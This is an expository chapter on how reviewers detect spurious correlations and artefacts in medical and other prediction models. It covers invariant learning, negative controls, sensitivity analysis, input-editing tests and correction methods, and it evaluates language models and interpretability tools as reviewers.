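Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, tested invariant risk minimization on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape matched the correct label 75% of the time in both training environments. Its colour matched the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test images. An ordinary network relied on colour and got 14.5% of the test images right. Invariant risk minimization got 66.4% right, not far below the 72.1% for a network given only the shapes.

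Invariant causal prediction would select no features here, because each label is equally common in both environments and so the empty subset passes the invariance test. Invariant risk minimization chooses the most accurate of the stable options but, unlike invariant causal prediction, does not guarantee that what it selects is a cause.

It has also worked less well in large networks. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this mostly to overfitting. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so refitting cannot improve the fit and the penalty disappears, even if the network uses colour. Sreekumar and Boddeti observe that ordinary training remains hard to beat despite the many methods proposed to replace it.

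### Why the environment labels matter

Many datasets combine several sources without recording which example came from which. Lin and colleagues show that the stable features of such a dataset cannot, in general, be identified without further information. Their example uses the same probabilities as the coloured digits, with two environments of equal size.

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
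|---|---|---|
| If shape is the stable feature | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| If colour is the stable feature | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |
| Combined data in either case | 75% | 85% |

The combined data are identical. Both features match the label in 63.75% of images, only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. This is another case of observational equivalence, and Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for any such mixture.

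Some methods nevertheless try to infer the environments from the combined data. One of them, EIIL, trains an ordinary model and divides the examples according to that model's behaviour. This assumes that the model has relied on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on the coloured digits and on a second dataset in which colour was the stable feature.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
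|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL treated shape as the stable feature both times. Its good result on the first dataset came from an assumption that happened to be true there.

Lin and colleagues' method divides the data using extra information, such as when or where each example was collected. They derive conditions under which this identifies the stable features. A hospital could divide its data by admission date, but this would help only if the suspect association differed between the periods.

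### Negative controls

A negative control is an input or outcome for which a suspected mechanism should produce no association. If an association appears anyway, something other than that mechanism is producing it.

One explanation for the asthma component was that staff often fail to record asthma in patients who die soon after arrival. Glaucoma, an eye disease, could serve as a control because doctors have no reason to send someone with pneumonia to intensive care for it. Suppose that 10% of patients have glaucoma, that it makes no difference to survival and that 11% of all patients die. If staff record it for 90% of the survivors who have it but only 50% of those who die, the death rate among patients with recorded glaucoma is

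(0.11 × 0.5) / (0.11 × 0.5 + 0.89 × 0.9) = 6.4%

compared with 11.4% among everyone else. A logistic regression would give glaucoma a coefficient of about −0.63, similar to the −0.54 for asthma in the invented hospital. A reviewer who found this would have good reason to suspect the charts.

A control can also be an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. For example, intensive care cannot change an X-ray taken before it began. If asthmatics already had healthier X-rays on arrival, their hospital care could not be the only explanation for their lower death rate. They might have sought help sooner, or doctors might have admitted milder cases. The Pittsburgh measurements are poorly suited to this test because some of them may already reflect treatment.

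The reviewer has to know that the control is unrelated to the suspected mechanism but could be affected by the rival one. Glaucoma, for example, is more common in old people, so the reviewer should compare patients of the same age. Finding no association with the control is weaker evidence than finding one, because staff might record glaucoma carefully and asthma carelessly.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

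Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association. In the invented hospital, patients without asthma die 11/6.7 = 1.64 times as often as asthmatics. Suppose a reviewer knows only these death rates and suspects that the asthmatics had milder pneumonia.

Let a be how many times as common severe pneumonia is among the other patients as among asthmatics, and b how many times as often severe cases die as mild ones. If asthma itself makes no difference, the largest ratio of death rates that severity can produce is

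a · b / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 2, the result is 1.33, which is less than the 1.64 needed. If they are equal, each must be at least 2.67 to reach 1.64. A hidden factor cannot explain the whole difference if both numbers are below 2.67.

A numerical example makes it easier to judge whether such a factor is plausible. Suppose that 20% of severe cases and 4% of mild ones die, whether or not the patient has asthma. If 17% of the asthmatics and 44% of the others have severe pneumonia, the death rates are 6.7% and 11%, as in the records. The arithmetic is the same whether the difference in severity comes from a confounder or from doctors' decisions about whom to admit.

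The association in the real pneumonia data is weaker. Lengerich and colleagues' estimate implies that a patient with a 10% risk without asthma would have an 8.2% risk with it, a ratio of 1.22. Values of 1.74 for both a and b would be enough to explain this ratio, as long as the hidden factor adds to what the other inputs already record. Small differences in how ill patients were could therefore account for the asthma pattern. The calculation does not show that these differences existed, and the reviewer has to judge how large they could have been.

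### Editing the input and watching the output

Another kind of test changes an input and observes the model's output. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, second sentences with words such as "never" and "not" often contradict the first, so a model may use those words as a shortcut.

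A large language model read sample pairs without their labels and proposed 625 candidate cues, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers had 172. They tested whether each cue was associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selected the ten best. The same model then rewrote sentences to remove a cue while keeping the correct answer the same, and a second language model checked the result. The effect of a cue is

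Δp = probability of the associated label after the edit − probability before it

averaged over the rewritten pairs. The researchers counted a model as relying on the cue if the average fell by more than three percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Removing shared words from the two sentences lowered BERT's probability of "implies" by up to 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability of "contradicts" by about 8. The one cue that neither model relied on by this standard, an "always" or "every" followed by a "never" or "no", had the strongest association with a label. But the test for it used only 27 pairs, and BERT's average still fell by 7 points, so the models may rely on it.

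In a human check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct answer. An edit may also change other things about a sentence, and the program often removed several cues at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat Δp as an upper limit on the effect of a single cue.

For film reviews, the result depends on the rules for editing. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" are strongly associated with whether a review is positive, yet the test found that BERT relied on none of the 13 cues examined. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. But the edited review had to remain as negative or positive as before, so other words could still convey that opinion. The result therefore shows only that BERT did not need those particular words, and the model may still have used other words of praise and criticism.

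When classifying online comments as toxic or not, both models relied on all ten cues tested, including insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" and mentions of racial or ethnic groups. Removing the insults lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, and removing the group mentions lowered it by about 49. A moderator would want the model to respond to the insults but not to the mere mention of a group, but the test gives no reason to treat the two cues differently.

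The instructions to the language model that proposes the cues define a spurious pattern as one that is "not logically necessary for the classification". Because a comment can be toxic without an insult, an insult can meet that definition and still be good evidence of toxicity.

*ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the outside judgement explicit. It tests models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein, comparing the effect of editing parts of the input that prior knowledge marks as relevant with the effect of editing an equal number of other parts. It calls the second kind of edit "spurious", but states that the prior knowledge does not represent the true causal structure.

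Editing the input to a transparent predictor reveals almost nothing new. In the invented hospital's model, changing a patient's asthma entry from "yes" to "no" raises the log-odds of death by 0.54, which anyone can read from the coefficient.

### What correction methods have to be told

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods meant to stop a network from using a spurious cue. It tests them on images, including tissue samples whose colour reveals the hospital they came from and faces with a watermark that is usually bolder when the person smiles. Most of the training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each group that contradicted the shortcut.

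Four of the methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. Such labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups images by the parts that most influenced the network. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups of images and then over the five datasets on which they tested both kinds of label. Without correction, this average was 63.7%.

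| Method | How it works | What someone must supply | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Cue labels for some images | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | Cue labels for all images | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the network's internal features | Cue labels for some images | 77.6% | 74.3% |
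| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Cue labels for some images | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that a teacher has labelled | A teacher who can classify images correctly | 85.0% | Not needed |

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. It worked well when the cue was the brightness of the background, but not when the cue was a person's gender. In some tissue samples, it grouped images by a black bar at the edge instead of by the colour. The researchers usually had to draw the groups by hand, and they knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

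CFKD needs no labels for the cue because it relies on a teacher's knowledge instead. It edits an image until the network changes its answer, and the teacher decides whether the correct answer has changed too. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious association. In practice, the teacher would have to be a human expert, who might share the network's mistake. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

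The small validation sets made it hard to choose the best settings for any method. Most had only two images from each rare group, so a network's measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. DFR was at a further disadvantage because it normally uses images the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse the training images.

The table lists what each source of evidence requires and the question it can answer.

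| Method | Knowledge required | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | That the trial resembles the deployment setting | What happens on average if someone changes the treatment? |
| Natural experiment | That the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment | What does the treatment do for patients whose care depended on the instrument? |
| Invariant causal prediction | Environment labels, no hidden common causes, and an unchanged link from the causes to the outcome | Which inputs can we identify as direct causes? |
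| Invariant risk minimization | Labels for environments in which the spurious association differs | Which learned features have a stable relation to the outcome? |
| Negative control | An input or outcome that only the rival explanation would affect | Is there evidence for the rival explanation? |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the strength of a hidden factor | Could a hidden factor explain the association? |
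| Editing the input | Edits that change the cue and little else | Does the model rely on the cue? |
| Correction methods | Labels for the cue, or a reliable teacher | Can the model work without a cue that someone has judged spurious? |

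## Inspecting models in domains where reviewers lack expertise

Randomised trials, negative controls and correction methods all depend on existing knowledge. A reviewer of a pneumonia model can ask a doctor whether asthma is dangerous. If a readable model relies on a protein that nobody has studied, the reviewer can still read the protein's coefficient exactly but has no expectation to compare it with.

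### How inspection loses power

Suppose a reviewer knows enough to judge a share k of a model's components, with a hit rate h and a false alarm rate f. The reviewer's verdicts on the other components cannot depend on whether they are spurious, so the reviewer rejects the same share r of the spurious ones and the sound ones. Overall,

hit rate = k · h + (1 − k) · r

false alarm rate = k · f + (1 − k) · r

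and the difference between the two is k · (h − f). This assumes that spurious components are equally common among the familiar and the unfamiliar ones.

In the earlier example with 50 components, the hit rate was 40% and the false alarm rate 15%, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the reviewer could judge only a fifth of the components, the gap would shrink to five points. The hit rate would be 8% and the false alarm rate 3% if the reviewer kept every unfamiliar component. Rejecting them all instead would raise the rates to 88% and 83%, and would leave only eight of the 50 components. Making the model easier to read would not change these figures unless it also helped the reviewer judge more components.

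An unfamiliar component may be a discovery, a proxy for something familiar, or an artefact of how the data were collected. In several well-known cases, models used signals that experts had not known about. Most of these models were neural networks, so researchers first had to work out what the signal was. Once they had a candidate, they still had to determine which of the three it was, as a reviewer of a transparent model must.

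### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its ranking score was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference that would explain this. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that the result had fascinated many eye doctors but that nobody had yet replicated it.

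*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a second network, which clinicians trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It identified sex correctly for 86.5% of the people in a test set from the same study and 78.6% of those in a set of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Chance would not easily explain the drop, but the signal was clearly not limited to one collection of images. In the hospital's photographs, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the network used the fovea, although the photographs of diseased eyes may also differ in image quality or the patients' ages.

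Researchers could check these predictions without understanding the signal, because the records already contained each person's sex. Finding out what the network had used took more work. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* describes one attempt, in which researchers trained a network using 4,746 photographs and looked at where explanation tools suggested the sexes differed. They turned these suggestions into measurable properties of the retina, shortlisted the promising ones on 100 other photographs, and tested them on 400 more.

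Men had a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and their blood vessels had more branches and branching points. The differences were small. Their effect sizes d, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread within each sex, were 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30. If a measurement is normally distributed with the same spread in both sexes, the best cut-off classifies people with an accuracy of

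Φ(d / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest of the three differences gives 56%. All three together would give 59% if they were independent, whereas 86.5% would require a d of about 2.2. So even if all three differences are real, they probably account for only a small part of what the networks use.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise such features. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards their scores rose, with an effect size of 2.63. An effect size here measures the improvement in standard deviations, so it does not show how often the doctors were right. If the standard deviation was five percentage points, for example, the average rose by about 13 points.

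New photographs with reliable labels therefore settled whether some of the proposed differences exist, but not why they exist or whether a model of eye disease should use them. Such a model might be using the vessels as a proxy for sex, which could help it forecast a disease that is more common in men. Using this proxy could also cause harm, for instance if doctors had missed the disease more often in women than in men.

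### Race in X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. The researchers tested explanations a doctor might think of, including body-mass index, breast density and differences in disease, but none of these predicted race much better than chance. The networks also kept much of their ability when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could hardly recognise them.

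Here, testing hypotheses ruled out several explanations but did not find one that worked. The signal for race could come from anatomy, from how hospitals take and process images, or from both. A reviewer who does not know what this signal looks like cannot recognise it in another model. A network that detects lung disease could use race as a proxy, and a heat map over the lungs would still look reasonable.

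If the records include race, a reviewer can still compare the model's error rates between groups. This may reveal that the model treats the groups differently, but it does not show which part of the image is responsible.

### Proposed biomarkers

A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease or other bodily state. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* looked for new ones in scans of patients with age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. A network grouped the scans without medical labels. Two teams, each with a senior and a junior ophthalmologist, then looked at ten random images from each group and suggested up to three features the images shared.

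This procedure can separate kinds of patient that current grading systems combine. But the teams had to describe the groups in existing clinical terms, and one example the researchers give is "poor image quality". These reviewers could recognise a group of blurry scans as an artefact because everybody knows what a blurry picture looks like. They would have had more trouble with an artefact that looked like tissue.

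In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues reviewed programs that flag unusual areas in retinal images. They conclude that the programs can find established biomarkers without prior information about them, especially those with strong contrast and clear outlines. They say the programs could also discover new ones. Finding established biomarkers is a reasonable test of such a program, but it does not show how many of its unfamiliar findings would be real.

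Studies of genes and proteins are more prone to artefacts because they measure thousands of quantities at once. *Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data* warns that confounders and selection bias can make biomarkers unreliable when researchers identify them by prediction alone.

An invented example shows how. A protein has no connection with a disease, but its measured level rises when a blood sample waits overnight before analysis. The clinic leaves 80% of patients' samples overnight and only 20% of healthy volunteers' samples, because the volunteers come in the morning. The protein reads high in 90% of samples that waited and 10% of the others. It is therefore high in

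0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of patients and 26% of volunteers. A logistic regression gives it a coefficient of +2.09, so a high reading multiplies the predicted odds of disease by eight. A second clinic with the same routine would confirm the finding.

A laboratory technician who knew about the delay could quickly explain the coefficient, which an expert on the protein might not find suspicious. A reviewer who lacks biological knowledge can therefore still help by asking how staff collected, stored and measured the samples. If the clinic recorded the waiting times, the reviewer could compare samples that waited equally long, and the difference would disappear.

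Even experts' explanations can mislead. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments about whether readable models help science. Supporters of readable models say that an unknown correlation might turn out to be a real biological relationship. Critics reply with cases from medical history. Doctors gave patients drugs for irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs caused more of them. Surgeons also long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, because of a theory that clinical trials later disproved. So an unfamiliar component still needs testing even when someone can propose a convincing mechanism for it.

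### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* recovered many human chess concepts from its network, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have.

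They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with an inferior continuation that it had considered from the same position. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of each, the method looks for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

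The concept must be at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one, and v should use as few parts of the network as possible.

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts by teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet have it. They kept only the concepts that helped this version in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could. This left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

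Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with these signs and this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be statistically significant.

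Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept. An answer counted as correct when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The evidence that its moves are good comes from outside the study, chiefly from the games it wins.

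Grandmasters can also check individual moves by calculation. In one puzzle, the grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, and only then retreated it to the same square. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade beginners learn never to make. White stands better after it because Black's pawn has moved, and would be lost otherwise. A grandmaster who had never seen the idea could follow the line and confirm that it works.

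Medicine rarely offers the kind of check that chess does, where the rules are complete, a position can be replayed any number of times, and every game has a clear result. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new concepts are easier to validate there than in science or medicine.

They also found the new concepts difficult to describe. They argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, so a truly new concept may need a new word. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without labels. A reviewer who relies on labels would have the same trouble as with the two names for chest pain in the pneumonia data.

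### Language models as reviewers

A reviewer who lacks medical knowledge could ask a language model trained on the medical literature. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tried this with GPT-4 and an Explainable Boosting Machine trained on the Pittsburgh pneumonia data. They converted each curve to a text list of intervals, with a score and confidence limits for each. The text for the whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so their program sent one curve at a time, collected GPT-4's notes on anything odd, and then prompted it for a ranked summary.

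GPT-4 identified the fall in predicted risk when creatinine rises above 5. It suggested that there might be too few such patients or that they might receive more aggressive care. The second suggestion is close to the explanation that doctors and statisticians have since examined. GPT-4 also suggested aggressive treatment as a reason for the lower risk at very low sodium levels. These suggestions would have given someone with no medical training useful questions to take to a hospital.

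GPT-4's summary listed heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin (a blood protein), immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium, but not asthma, chronic lung disease or chest pain. All six listed inputs are numerical, so the list doesn't show how well GPT-4 handled yes-or-no components. GPT-4 also mistakenly called it counterintuitive that risk falls as systolic pressure rises, because high blood pressure is usually dangerous. In a patient with a severe infection, low pressure is the more urgent danger.

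Checking a language model's answers also takes expertise. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 calculated a probability of 57.2% using only the age curve's score of 0.29. Lengerich and colleagues marked this as correct, but the calculation leaves out the model's baseline. With the baseline of −2.197 from the 2015 pneumonia model, the answer would be about 13%, which is far more plausible in a dataset where 11% of patients died.

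Lengerich and colleagues worried more about contamination. The pneumonia records are not public, but GPT-4 may have learned from the several papers that discuss models trained on them. To illustrate this danger, they asked the older GPT-3.5 to list the surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it any model. It listed five, with explanations, including a claim that smokers died less often. Given the same request, GPT-4 replied that it could not see a model. A plausible list of surprises is therefore weak evidence that a language model has used the curves it was given. A better test is to change the model under review and check whether the list changes too.

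### A blinded test on stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months, using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. They then made 24 copies of the models and planted one flaw in each. A third of the copies underestimated the risk for some group of patients, a third reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and a third had a sudden step at an arbitrary value.

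The reviewer was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send a model data for invented patients and see the predictions, but it could not see the model's internal workings. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. It reviewed each model three separate times.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 reviews. All three misses were of the same flaw, a reversal of the smallest effect in the set. A script that Liu and Yang had written with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24 flaws. Astra had the harder task because the script included a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply its own.

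Astra also produced many false alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described steps that existed but were small, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Only 22 of the 113 checkable complaints that an effect contradicted medical knowledge passed, and the planted reversals account for at least 21 of these. When Astra found a flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But 21 of 24 reviews of unaltered models also listed problems, and the first one passed the test in only six.

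Liu and Yang added these flaws after training, so the flaws made the model's predictions disagree with the patients' records, and comparing predictions with outcomes could have exposed many of them. The asthma component, by contrast, agrees with the records. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can find large errors in a well-studied field, but it does not measure how well one recognises an accurate component that would be dangerous in a new use.

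The study also bears on whether a language model can find relationships beyond those in the literature it learned from. For the unaltered models, Astra listed 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Liu and Yang tested each relationship on patients who joined the trial later. They counted it as holding if it had the predicted direction after adjustment for the 25 inputs and its confidence interval excluded zero. They compared Astra with a regression scan, which lists the strongest associations in the training data without using medical knowledge.

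| Source | Relationships proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% of 103 |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% of 82 |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% of 79 |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% of 17 |

Astra and the scan are about equal in the last column, which gives the fairer comparison because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its best candidates. Counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's relationships passed both checks, and the scan had also found 16 of them. Some of the relationships that failed may be real effects too small to detect in about 7,600 patients. Astra also estimated which relationships would hold, but its estimates predicted this only weakly, with a ranking score of 0.66.

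On this evidence, a language model can give a reviewer knowledge that other people already have, but it has shown little advantage over a simple statistical program in identifying which unfamiliar relationships are real. The trial is public and much analysed, so Astra may have known some of its results. A relationship that holds in later patients of the same trial may still be non-causal.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) asked language models to work out the rules of hidden systems, and found that they did better when they could choose which inputs to test. When the hidden system was a computer program, the models tended to propose rules that were too complicated, and choosing inputs helped less as the programs became harder. When it was an equation, they tended to overlook parts of it, and choosing inputs helped more in difficult cases. But querying a prediction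 model shows only how the model behaves, not what would happen to asthmatics at home.

### Features inside neural networks

Researchers also try to make parts of large neural networks readable. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person names a feature after looking at the texts that activate it.

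Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to make a classifier rely less on a spurious cue. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They identified the features that influenced the classifier, and a person marked those that seemed irrelevant to the task, mostly features about gender. Switching these features off made the classifier rely much less on gender and much more on profession, and required no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

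The method replaces extra data with a person's judgement, which was easy in this case because most readers can recognise a feature that responds to "she" and know that it should not affect whether the model classifies somebody as a nurse. For a network that analyses protein sequences or X-rays, the reviewer would need to know which features are relevant to the disease, which may be what the researchers hope to learn.

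Naming a feature can be difficult even with familiar concepts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation program whose training texts mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and the training texts fit both readings. If it responds to men, the program is following Spanish grammar, but if it responds to doctors, the program is treating every doctor as male.

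A reviewer who mislabeled the neuron would either remove a useful neuron or keep a biased one. Sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, would distinguish the two readings, but the reviewer must think of both readings to write them. An unfamiliar signal may have a second reading that nobody has considered.

Lee and colleagues also point out that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training texts. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that a claim about what a feature means should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict how the network will behave on new inputs. A claim could pass all these tests and the feature could still be spurious for a particular use, because the tests only concern what the network does.

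### Overseeing systems that know more than their reviewers

If a system becomes more capable than the people who inspect it, more of its components will be unfamiliar to them, and k in the formula above will fall. Reviewers who accept only what they recognise will discard whatever makes the system better than they are. In the chess study, they would reject the moves the grandmasters could learn from. If reviewers instead defer to the system because of its record, they will also accept its artefacts. This risk is small for AlphaZero, because it learned from games whose results were always correct. The risk is greater for a medical model, because it learns from hospital records, which contain the effects of treatment, selection and coding.

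Reviewers who lack expertise in a field can still use statistics to test a model's components, because they don't have to recognise a component to test it. The researchers who studied retinas did not know in advance how men's and women's eyes differ, but learned this from new photographs. Suppose a model has 100 unfamiliar components, of which 10 reflect something real and the others are chance patterns. A test that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly passes 5% of the others will pass, on average, 8 real components and 4.5 chance ones. Repeating the test on fresh data leaves about 6.4 real components and 0.2 chance ones.

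Now suppose that five of the 90 others are artefacts like the overnight blood samples, and that the fresh data come from clinics with the same routine. The artefacts pass as often as the real effects, so 3.2 of them survive both rounds and make up a third of the survivors. Further rounds at similar clinics would not reduce this share. The reviewer needs data in which the artefact is absent, and to find them needs some idea of what the artefact might be.

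Reviewers may also be unable to observe the outcome they need. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects the chess work with an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods which find concepts without human labels should keep working on systems with superhuman abilities. These methods may well find the concepts, but to learn whether a concept is sound for a use, someone still has to see what happens when people act on it. A chess game shows this within hours and harms nobody. Testing whether asthmatics are safe at home would put patients at risk, and a plan whose effects take decades would produce no result before the decision is due.
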